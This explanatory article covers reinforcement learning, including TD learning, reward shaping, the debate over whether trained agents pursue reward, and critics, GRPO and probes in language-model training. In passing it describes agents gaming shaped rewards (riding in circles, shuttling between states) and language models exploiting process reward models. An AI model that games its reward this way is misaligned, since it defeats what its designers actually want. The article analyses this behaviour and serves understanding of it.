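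In another maze, Sutton and Barto opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route intact. Dyna-Q never found it. Its model did not include the shortcut, so more planning only strengthened its preference for the old route. A variant called Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut because it added a bonus to the simulated reward for actions the agent had not tried for a long time.

Researchers have long argued over whether model-free or model-based learning matters more in people and animals. Some hold that most of this learning is model-free. Sutton and Barto think the contrast has been exaggerated, because both methods estimate values by looking ahead and updating earlier estimates.

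### When the estimates converge, and when they diverge

Sutton's 1988 paper contained the first proof that a TD method converges to the correct predictions. The proof covered TD(0) with predictions that are weighted sums of features, and it showed only that the average prediction becomes correct. Later, stronger proofs showed that, for a fixed policy and a table of values, TD(0) converges to the true values with probability 1. This holds if the agent keeps visiting every state and the learning rate falls slowly enough to correct any initial error but fast enough for the effect of chance to die out. With a constant learning rate, the estimates keep fluctuating in response to recent episodes.

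Q-learning converges to the optimal action values under similar conditions, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. SARSA also needs its policy to eventually become greedy, always picking the action with the highest estimate. None of these results shows that TD learning is faster than Monte Carlo estimation. TD learning has usually been faster in practice on tasks that involve chance, but Sutton and Barto still described the general question as open in 2018.

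The guarantees can fail when an agent combines function approximation (such as a neural network in place of a table), bootstrapping, and off-policy training (learning from data that do not come from the policy it is evaluating). Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad".

A case with a single weight, w, shows how it happens. Suppose the estimate for one state is w and the estimate for the next is 2w. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0 and the right weight is 0. The weight starts at 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The step from the first state to the second gives a TD error of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so the update raises w to 1.08. This also raises the estimate for the second state, so the target moves further away. If the agent trains only on this step, w grows by 8% each time and passes 2,000 after 100 updates.

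On-policy training would prevent this. An agent that reaches the second state also has to leave it, and if the episode then ends with a reward of 0, that step gives a large negative error. Training on both steps reduces w by about 35% per episode. Off-policy data can include the first step many times without the second.

Sutton and Barto also describe an example by Leemon Baird with seven states and eight weights, in which the weights grow without limit at any positive learning rate, even though they could represent the true values exactly. An agent that uses only two parts of the triad can avoid this instability, but each part is hard to give up. Large tasks need function approximation, bootstrapping saves memory and often speeds up learning, and off-policy training lets an agent learn about many policies from one stream of experience. DQN, the Atari program, used all three and still learned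 to play well.

### From animal conditioning to a general method

TD learning grew partly out of models of classical conditioning, in which an animal or person learns that one event predicts another. If a bell regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, a person starts to blink at the bell. The leading model, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, adjusts the strength of such associations after each trial. Its rule is nearly identical to one the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960, which corrects a prediction by comparing it with the outcome.

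Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, pointed out that the Rescorla–Wagner model treats a trial as a single unit, so it makes no prediction about how the interval between the bell and the puff affects learning, even though the effect is strong. Their own 1981 model worked from moment to moment, but it wrongly predicted that a person would learn no positive association if the signal and the puff ended together, as they do in a standard type of experiment.

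The 1987 model corrected this by treating the presence of the puff, rather than its start and end, as the reinforcing event. At each moment, the change in an association is the TD error multiplied by an eligibility trace of the signal. The "reward" in this equation is the strength of the puff, so the model learns a forecast, like the general value functions described earlier, and a high prediction means that the person can expect something unpleasant.

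A year later, Sutton separated the method from conditioning and reward, and presented it as a general way to learn predictions. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises the forecast made in conditions like Monday's without waiting for Saturday. Barto (1990) also treated the conditioning model as a computational method for engineering problems.

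Sutton suggested from some details of conditioning that animals may use a TD method. This evidence comes from behaviour, and different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The 1987 paper describes its model as a set of rules for a single neuron-like unit, but Sutton and Barto note that a nervous system could implement it in other ways.

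## How does value differ from reward?

An agent receives a reward at each step, but it has to predict a state's value, which covers all the reward from that state onwards. The value can therefore be higher or lower than the immediate reward. Consider an agent that moves at random in the 25-square grid. One special square pays 10 whenever the agent leaves it, but its value is only 8.8 because the move puts the agent beside an edge, where it will probably bump into the edge and lose reward. The other special square pays 5 and has a value of 5.3, because it moves the agent to a square with a small positive value.

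Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and are estimated only to get more of it. An agent should still choose its actions by value, since the action with the highest immediate reward may lead to a state from which little reward follows. For example, the can-collecting robot did best on a low battery by recharging, though this brought no reward on the next step.

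A value estimate can also be wrong. If an agent expects 10 for leaving C and receives 4, the 4 is evidence that its estimate was wrong. The reward itself can't be wrong in this way, because the problem contains nothing to check it against. If the designer meant to give 10, the reward doesn't match the designer's intention, but the agent's estimate still has to match the reward.

Psychologists use "reward" differently, to mean an object or event that an animal will work for. They distinguish primary rewards, such as food, from secondary rewards, such as money, which are rewarding because they predict primary ones. In reinforcement learning terms, a person who is handed a banknote may receive no reward but moves to a state with a higher value. For Sutton and Barto, reward is a number, more like a signal inside the brain than an object or event in the world, and a memory or hallucination could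 trigger it. They doubt that an animal's brain contains a single signal like this, and treat the number as a summary of many signals.

### A toll in the corridor

The TD error is easy to confuse with reward and value because it is calculated from both. A small change to the corridor shows how the three differ. Suppose the step from A to B has a reward of −1 and there is no side door. C is still worth 10 and B is still worth 9, but A is now worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1.

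Once the agent has learned these values, the payment for leaving C drops from 10 to 4 without warning. On its next trip the agent gets these numbers:

| Step | Reward | Value of the state reached | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 9 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 − 7.1 = 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Out of C | 4 | 0 | 4 + 0 − 10 = −6 |

The step from A to B has a negative reward but leads to a state of high value. Its TD error is 0 because the agent already expected the toll. The step out of C is the only one with a positive reward and the only one with a negative TD error. If the toll fell from 1 to 0.5, the step from A to B would have a negative reward (−0.5) and a positive TD error (0.5).

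On the next trip, the agent's estimate for C is lower, so the step from B to C also has a negative TD error, even though its reward is still 0.

Sutton and Barto call the TD error a reinforcement signal, meaning the number that determines how much a learning rule changes the agent. The reward is only one part of the TD error, and a reward that the agent fully predicts changes nothing. Some simpler algorithms use the reward alone as the reinforcement signal, which helps explain why people confuse the two. What counts as reward also depends on which system one treats as the agent. Sutton and Barto describe an actor made of many neuron-like units, each of which adjusts itself to maximize the TD error, so the TD error is the reward for each unit.

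How well things are going for the agent as it leaves C therefore depends on whether we judge by the reward (4), the error (−6) or the remaining value (0).

### What the zero point does

In a task that never ends, the zero point of the value scale is arbitrary, so a value of 0 isn't necessarily neutral and a negative value isn't necessarily bad. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every state's value by 10, the discounted sum of an endless run of 1s. A state worth 9 becomes worth −1. Every action value also falls by 10, so the best action in each state doesn't change.

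Just after the change, the agent's estimates are out of date and every TD error is 1 lower than before. Once the estimates have fallen by 10, the error for a step is

(R − 1) + 0.9 × [V(s′) − 10] − [V(s) − 10] = R + 0.9V(s′) − V(s)

because −1 − 9 + 10 = 0. The errors are back where they started. Doubling every reward would also leave the best policy alone, although it would double the values and the errors.

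Whether values are positive or negative can depend on how the designer happens to set the rewards. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can give a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, or 0 for those steps and −1 whenever the pole falls. Both schemes favour keeping the pole up as long as possible, but the values are positive under the first and never above 0 under the second, however well the agent balances. Researchers who interpret positive values as hope and negative values as fear therefore need a reason for putting zero where they do.

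In an episodic task, the zero point of reward does matter. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the original corridor, without the toll, lowers the value of C by 1, B by 1.9 and A by 2.71, because the agent has more steps ahead of it in A than in C. A large enough shift changes the best policy. With the side door back in place, going forward from B is worth 9 and the door is worth 5. If every reward is 5 lower, the door is worth 0 and going forward is worth −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, so the agent should take the door, which ends the episode sooner.

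Adding the same amount to every reward can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent may also stand still, and the designer adds 2 to every reward, including the reward for standing still. Leaving C then gives a reward of 12, but standing still in C forever has a value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy never leaves C.

This problem arises because the end state has a value of 0 by definition, so adding a constant to every reward changes the value of continuing but not the value of having stopped. If the end state kept giving the extra reward forever, every value would shift by the same amount and the best policy would stay the same, as in a task that never ends.

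### Reward shaping

Designers often want to add rewards because an agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it gets any reward. Extra rewards along the way can guide the agent, but they can also mislead it. For example, a program that learns to ride a bicycle to a goal, with a bonus for staying balanced, may earn the most reward by riding in circles.

The same thing can happen in the corridor if the agent can step back from B to A. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 for every arrival in B, to encourage progress towards the exit. An agent that starts in A and goes straight to the exit gets 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever gets 2 on every second step, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5, so it is best never to exit.

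Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer first gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A potential-based bonus equals the potential of the state the agent enters, discounted by one step, minus the potential of the state it leaves. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this bonus, which rewards improvement, with one that simply rewards the agent for being in a promising state.

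With potentials of 2 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C and 0 for the end state, the corridor's rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Side door | 5 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 |
| Out of C | 10 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |

The agent now receives a bonus for each step towards the exit. Shuttling no longer gains reward, since a round trip from A yields 1.6 + 0.9 × (−2.2) = −0.38. Going forward from B is worth 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 and the side door is worth 1, so the gap between them is still 4. In general, the bonuses lower every action value in a state by that state's potential, so the ranking of the actions and their advantages don't change. The TD errors are also unchanged once the estimates have adjusted.

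In a task that never ends, shifting every reward by a constant is a special case of this. A potential of 10 in every state gives a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on every step, which is the subtraction in the previous example. In an episodic task, the end state has no potential, so the last step would need a bonus of −10, but a uniform shift gives it −1.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus of another form can make the best policy worse in some environment, though it may do no harm in a particular one. For example, a bonus of 1 for reaching B would not make shuttling worthwhile. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the positive half of the result was partly a rediscovery, since Porteus had described such transformations in 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterised all changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

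The potential can serve as an initial estimate of value. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial action values include the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the bonuses. Sutton and Barto recommend putting hints into the initial value estimates, where experience can correct them, rather than changing the reward.

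If the potentials equal the best achievable values (8.1, 9 and 10 in the corridor), the new reward equals the original task's TD error, which is 0 for every step towards the exit and −4 for the side door. An agent could then act perfectly by looking only at the next reward, because that reward already accounts for what comes later. An observer could not tell from the agent's behaviour which of the two reward functions it had. Sutton and Barto mention the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. One policy can be the best for many reward functions. We therefore can't tell just by watching a person or an animal choose whether an outcome is rewarding in itself or valuable for what it leads to.

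### Where reward comes from

In most artificial agents, a designer writes the reward function. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they think it should be achieved. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even when doing so loses the game. Taking a piece is usually a sign that the program is more likely to win, so it belongs in the program's value estimates. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often make the mistake of combining things people want for their own sake with things they want only as means, and so reflect people's beliefs about how to reach their goals. When a goal is too hard to write down, designers can train a second network, called a reward model, to supply the reward.

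Animals have no designer to hand them rewards, and one old idea is that bodily needs do the job. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed, the reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces a need. In a simple version, D is the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, and

Rₜ₊₁ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

If an animal is 5 units short of water and drinks 2, the shortage falls to 3 and the reward is 2. If it is only 1 unit short, the same drink leaves it 1 unit over and the reward is 0. The reward therefore depends on how short of water the animal was, as well as on the water itself.

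Adding up these rewards with discounting gives

Gₜ = Dₜ − (1 − γ)(Dₜ₊₁ + γDₜ₊₂ + γ²Dₜ₊₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its present need, Dₜ, so it gets the highest return by keeping its future needs small. Value here measures expected relief, so a higher value does not necessarily mean greater wellbeing. An animal that is 5 units short of water and about to drink enough never to be thirsty again has a return of 5, while an animal that is never thirsty has a return of 0.

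Evolution determines which bodily states and sensations are rewarding. It selects for reproduction, but an animal cannot observe its own reproductive success in time to learn from it, so animals have evolved to find things they can sense rewarding. Sutton and Barto give the example of taste. Most animals cannot measure how nutritious a food is, but they find certain tastes rewarding. These preferences worked well in their ancestors' environments and may do harm in others.

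Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto explored this arrangement in computer experiments in 2009. An outer search, standing in for evolution, trained an agent with each of many reward functions and scored the result by a separate measure of success. Sutton and Barto report that success depended on details of the reward function that intuition would not have suggested, and that the best reward function was not always the measure of success itself. An agent with little time, information or computing power can sometimes get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different goal.

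Rewards can also come from the learning process. An agent may receive intrinsic reward for encountering something new, affecting its surroundings, or getting better at prediction. Such rewards make it explore even without external reward, and Sutton and Barto compare this behavior to curiosity and play.

People seem able to decide for themselves what counts as a reward. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) asked participants to learn which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, it produced an abstract picture that the experimenters had labelled as the goal just before the trial. Participants learned from these pictures, which had no prior worth to them, but not as well as from points. In the first experiment, with 54 people, they learned less well even when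 one picture was the goal for the whole block, and performance fell further as the number of goal pictures rose from one to four.

A second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of goal pictures the same and varied how easily a rule could describe them. Participants learned better when a single feature, such as colour, separated the goals from the other pictures. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people first hold a goal in working memory, which impairs learning somewhat, and later compress it into a simple rule that they apply automatically. Their evidence is behavioural, and they leave open how the brain might do this. If they are right, people partly control their reward functions, which is inconsistent with the standard picture. One can keep that picture by treating the part of the mind that sets goals as belonging to the environment of the part that learns.

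The word "critic" also has two meanings because people draw this boundary in different places. Some diagrams of reinforcement learning, including ones by Barto and Singh, show a critic in the environment that judges the agent's behaviour and sends it a reward. In an actor–critic agent, the critic is a part of the agent that receives the reward and learns to predict it, and its estimates can be wrong. Here "critic" always means the part of the agent that learns values.

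### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the natural assumption that an agent wants reward because its learning algorithm is supposed to maximise it. He argued that a reward changes the agent by strengthening whatever computations led up to it, and that this process does not guarantee an agent that cares about reward. He suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid implying that the agent must like it.

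Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over eating the pizza.

Once training has stopped, an agent that has learned to walk to the end of the corridor will still walk there even if leaving C no longer gives any reward, because its policy no longer changes. Similarly, if B had always contained a hidden switch that gave a reward of 100, an agent that never pressed it during training would have received no update towards pressing it. Neither agent fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer.

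The strength of this argument depends on how the agent learns and acts. An agent that keeps trying every action in every state will eventually press the switch, and the convergence proofs for Q-learning imply that it will then learn to prefer pressing it. Turner replied that these proofs probably have little bearing on capable agents in realistic settings, and no agent in a large environment can try everything. Critics also pointed to agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. "Pursuing reward" seems an accurate description of what these agents do. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan in this way.

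Even with that limit, the type of algorithm does not determine whether an agent pursues reward. One respondent pointed out to Turner that a model-free method might produce an agent that pursues reward, and a model-based method might produce one that does not. Others doubted that anyone had believed the view he was attacking, any more than people believe that evolution makes humans want as many copies of their DNA as possible. Turner answered that prominent writers had used this view to predict disaster, and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal.

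Value estimates are predictions of reward, and some agents act on them directly. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated return, so in one sense it aims at reward. Once training has stopped, though, it aims at the reward it learned to expect, and it will keep choosing a route that no longer yields any. In an actor–critic agent, only the actor chooses actions, so an engineer can discard the critic after training without changing how the agent behaves.

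*Two notions of a goal* addresses the dispute by distinguishing the target states that an agent acts to bring about from the success metrics that shape it during learning. Once training ends, only the target states still affect what the agent does. People keep learning while they act, so both affect them at once, and a person whose efforts stop succeeding may eventually aim for something else.

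## Do today's language models have value functions?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns by predicting the next token in huge amounts of existing text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. Some also train a critic at this stage, but they normally discard it afterwards, so the finished model has no separate value function. Several studies have tested whether the model's internal states contain something similar, with mixed results.

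### Text as states and actions

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes the usual way of treating a language model as an agent. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible token. The reward is 0 until the answer is complete, when the model receives a single score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers commonly set the discount factor to 1, so a correct answer is worth the same however long it is.

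When a language model generates text, each action adds a token, so the current text and the chosen token determine the next state. The randomness comes from how the model samples tokens. When the model works as an agent that runs commands or searches the web, the next state also depends on results that can't be predicted with certainty.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no discounting, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. If a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, the prompt has a value of 0.25. A good first step might raise this to 0.5, and an algebra mistake might then cut it to 0.1. The same text would have a higher value for a model that was better at catching its own mistakes.

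### PPO and its critic

Early work on training language models from human feedback mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor–critic method. The language model is the actor, and the critic is usually a second network built from a similar language model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number at each token, which is the critic's estimate of the final reward.

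Suppose a four-step answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. The critic's estimates before each step are 0.25, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. There are no rewards along the way, so the TD error for each of the first three steps is the change in the estimate. For the last step, it is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

PPO turns these errors into advantages by a method called generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

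The hat marks an estimate, and λ determines how much later errors count, much as it does in an eligibility trace. With γ = 1, the four steps get these advantages:

| Step | Critic's estimate before it | λ = 0 (the TD error) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

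When λ is 0, the first two steps get credit even though the answer was wrong, and the third step gets most of the blame. This is desirable if the critic's estimates are accurate, but it depends entirely on them. When λ is 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that step. A poor critic can't bias the result then, but luck in the rest of the answer affects every step.

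PPO uses these advantages to update the actor, but removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. This keeps a single batch of answers from changing the model too much.

Long answers make it harder to choose λ. If λ is 0.99, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00004 in the advantage of a token 1,000 places before the end, so that advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates. Qi and colleagues use a version of GAE that sets λ to 1 − 1/(αL) for an answer of L tokens and a constant α. With α at 0.5, the final reward has a weight of about 0.14 in the first token's advantage for any long answer.

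A critic also takes a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, notes in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that a critic is typically as large as the model it helps to train. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a critic roughly doubles the memory used during training and adds computation.

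### Reward models, process reward models and judges

Developers also use other networks to score a language model's text, and it is easy to mistake them for critics.

| Network | What it scores | How developers use the score |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | An unfinished answer, at each token | To calculate advantages |
| Reward model | A finished answer | As the reward |
| Process reward model | Each intermediate step | As extra reward along the way |
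| Language model as judge | Usually a finished answer, or two side by side | As the reward, or as data for training a reward model |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how some of these fit together in the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For mathematics and programming, the reward came from simple rules, such as checking the final answer against a reference answer. Helpfulness has no such rule, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its earlier model V3 judged which answer in each pair was better. V3 judged every pair four times with the answers in random order, because a judge can favour an answer for its position, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in average score. The reward model learned from V3's preferences, and its scores became R1's reward for helpfulness. Neither V3 nor the reward model had to predict how an unfinished answer would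 turn out.

A process reward model is closer to a critic because it also evaluates unfinished work, but Shan and colleagues point out that the two affect training differently. A process reward changes the training objective, so the model may learn to write steps that score well without helping to solve the problem (reward hacking). A critic's estimate serves as a baseline for comparison and leaves the objective unchanged on average, although an inaccurate critic can still bias the updates when λ is below 1.

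The other difference is that a critic has to predict how well a particular model will do, and knowing a lot of mathematics is not enough for that. Shan and colleagues found that GPT-5 predicted a much smaller model's chances of success poorly unless it had enough information about that model.

The distinction between a critic and a process reward model is less clear when developers train the process reward model by having a language model finish the solution many times from each step and counting the successes. That count is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's value, so the resulting network is a critic or a process reward model depending on how developers use it.

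*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers froze the critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, then continued training the language model with the critic's estimate as the only reward. With the raw estimate as reward, the model first did better than ordinary PPO and then lost the gain. When the researchers rounded the estimate to a yes or no, the model matched PPO with 19% fewer GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and without checking answers during that stage. In the terms used here, the frozen critic served as a reward model, even though it had learned its scores as value estimates.

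### GRPO compares answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes 8 answers, of which 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the four-step answer above were one of the wrong ones, all four steps would get −0.58, even though the first two had improved its chances. Good openings should appear more often in correct answers, so such errors tend to average out, but only over many groups of answers.

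If only 1 of the 8 answers is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the first example would be 0.75 and −0.25.

GRPO still estimates one value, since the mean of 0.25 is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value under the current policy. This estimate applies only at the start of the answer, and no network learns to predict it. When the same question comes up again, the model has to produce another group of answers to estimate the value. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work arguing that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity, but adds that evidence from other reinforcement learning tasks suggests a group average can't generally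 replace a critic.

Dropping the critic frees a lot of memory. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO needs two sets of weights, the current model and a reference copy used to limit how far the model changes, while PPO also needs the value function. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, puts the saving at close to half the memory of a training run.

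### DeepSeek's case against learned values

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. It rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following a set format. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Most open-source developers abandoned critics after this result, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026).

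DeepSeek's main objection to critics, apart from the computation they require, was that it is hard to predict the final reward from part of an answer. Reasoning models often correct themselves, so an early mistake may not affect the final reward. The value is still meaningful, though harder to estimate. If a model catches most of its mistakes, the correct estimate after a mistake is not much lower than before. But a critic whose estimates barely change during an answer adds little to the group average.

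DeepSeek also compared PPO and GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters (adjustable weights). PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly matched it with λ at 1. When λ is 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on an inaccurate critic's intermediate estimates than against having a critic. DeepSeek concluded that PPO could compete with GRPO but wasn't worth the extra tuning and memory.

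DeepSeek objected to process reward models because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is correct, and because the model being trained learns to exploit their scores. But it found them useful for ranking finished answers and for guiding a search.

DeepSeek also tried a method inspired by AlphaGo, in which a value model guided a search through possible continuations of an answer. Text can continue in far more ways than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, and the search sometimes got stuck on poor solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value model good enough for the system to keep improving. It said these failures did not mean the methods could never work, and Sutskever has since predicted that value functions will return.

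### The return of critics

Shan and colleagues think critics have failed partly because they must produce a number immediately. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, and repeated each experiment ten times. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and accuracy varied greatly from run to run. Results in complexity theory also support this explanation, since some value functions probably require more successive computational steps than a network can do in a single pass.

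Their own critic writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size and recent average reward of the model it is evaluating. Larger versions of this critic were more accurate, and the models it helped to train eventually did better on six mathematics benchmarks than those trained with an ordinary critic. Writing out the reasoning takes more computation than producing a single number.

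Other researchers have kept the ordinary critic and changed how they train it. Qi and colleagues noticed that critics sometimes predicted rewards above 1 or below 0, although the actual reward was always 1 or 0, so they restricted the predictions to between 0 and 1. They also trained the critic on the rewards the model received, without bootstrapping from the critic's own estimates. In some runs they showed the critic the reference answer, which the language model couldn't see. This helped the critic learn faster, but increased the risk of overfitting on a small set of problems. On mathematics, their method used one answer per question and matched or beat a version of GRPO that used 16. Both methods used the same total number of answers, so theirs could cover 16 times as many questions in each round. *EasyPPO* (2026) traces unstable critics to two other causes, the handling of answers that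 exceed the length limit and differences in how noisy the rewards are.

Critics may be most useful for agents, whose attempts at a task can take hundreds of turns and finish at very different times. With GRPO, training has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. Hou and colleagues replace the group with a single attempt per task and a critic. They update the critic twice for every update of the language model and freeze some of the critic's layers to keep it stable. They skip tool output when they calculate advantages, because the model didn't write it.

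On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, the model's score rose from 23.0% to 29.8%. GRPO with the same change to stabilise training reached 27.0%. On AIME 2025, with a Python tool, the scores were 97.3% and 93.5% respectively.

Part of this gain may come from pretraining the critic on a large amount of data. That pretrained critic is not public, and *Li²SAO* (2026) reports a version without it. This version still beat GRPO on agent tasks but did worse on ordinary reasoning. Models can also learn from single attempts without a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline, and training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

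Wei and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. With agents that work in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points at 128 and 512 attempts per update, but the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. Wei and colleagues trained each terminal agent only once per setting, so these results are less certain than those for their simpler tasks.

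They attribute the pattern to two kinds of error in an update. A larger batch averages out random error, but it can't correct a bias from the critic. A critic is therefore most useful when each answer takes a lot of computation to produce, as it does for agents on long tasks.

### What remains after training

DeepSeek has reported using GRPO to train V3 and R1. Hou and colleagues report that the Chinese company Z.AI used their method, which includes a critic, in training its open model GLM-5.2. In 2022, OpenAI described using PPO to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. There seem to be no comparably detailed accounts of how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their current flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies use critics.

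Even when developers train a language model with a critic, they normally leave the critic out of the finished product. Qi and colleagues could give their critic the reference answers because they would discard it after training. By then the critic has influenced the language model's weights, but the model no longer receives its estimates. An exception is a system that uses a value model to guide a search while it answers, as AlphaGo did when choosing moves. *GRPO-λ* (2025) mentions similar methods for language models, and DeepSeek found that a pretrained value model could improve answers in this way.

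### Can a model predict its own success?

A deployed language model still has a true value function, as every policy does, and it might also have learned to estimate its chances of success without a separate critic. Researchers look for such estimates with probes, which are small programs trained to make predictions from the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads and writes. In this case, the probe predicts whether the model's answer will be correct.

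*What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes a probe of models that could ask a question before answering. The probe used a model's hidden states before and after the question to predict how often the model would go on to answer correctly. Its predictions were reasonably accurate, and more so for larger models. By the definition used here, these predictions are value estimates, although the probe, not the model, makes them.

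Such a probe may only be detecting that some questions are harder than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with predictions based only on features of the question, such as its subject and type. The hidden states improved accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points overall and lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. Both differences were within the experiment's noise.

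*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that, early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once those predictions accounted for difficulty. They could still help distinguish correct from wrong attempts at the same question before the model had stated an answer. This is stronger evidence of something like a critic, because difficulty can't explain a difference between two attempts at the same question.

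A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about success, but not that the model uses it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) also intervenes on the network. It reports a small set of "value neurons" that carry information about expected reward, and "dopamine neurons" that track reward prediction errors. The interventions indicated that the value neurons were specifically tied to reward. These results don't establish that the model compares possible continuations by their value, as a Q-learning agent compares actions. The studies also looked for predictions of success, which are different from the emotion concepts that other researchers have studied inside language models.

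## Does the brain compute values and prediction errors?

The firing of many dopamine neurons changes much as a TD error would. These neurons lie in two small areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and release dopamine, a chemical that influences other brain cells. When experimenters make these neurons fire, animals often learn as if something had gone better than expected. Neuroscientists still dispute whether TD learning is the right explanation for these findings, and some doubt that the brain represents values at all.

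### Recordings from monkeys

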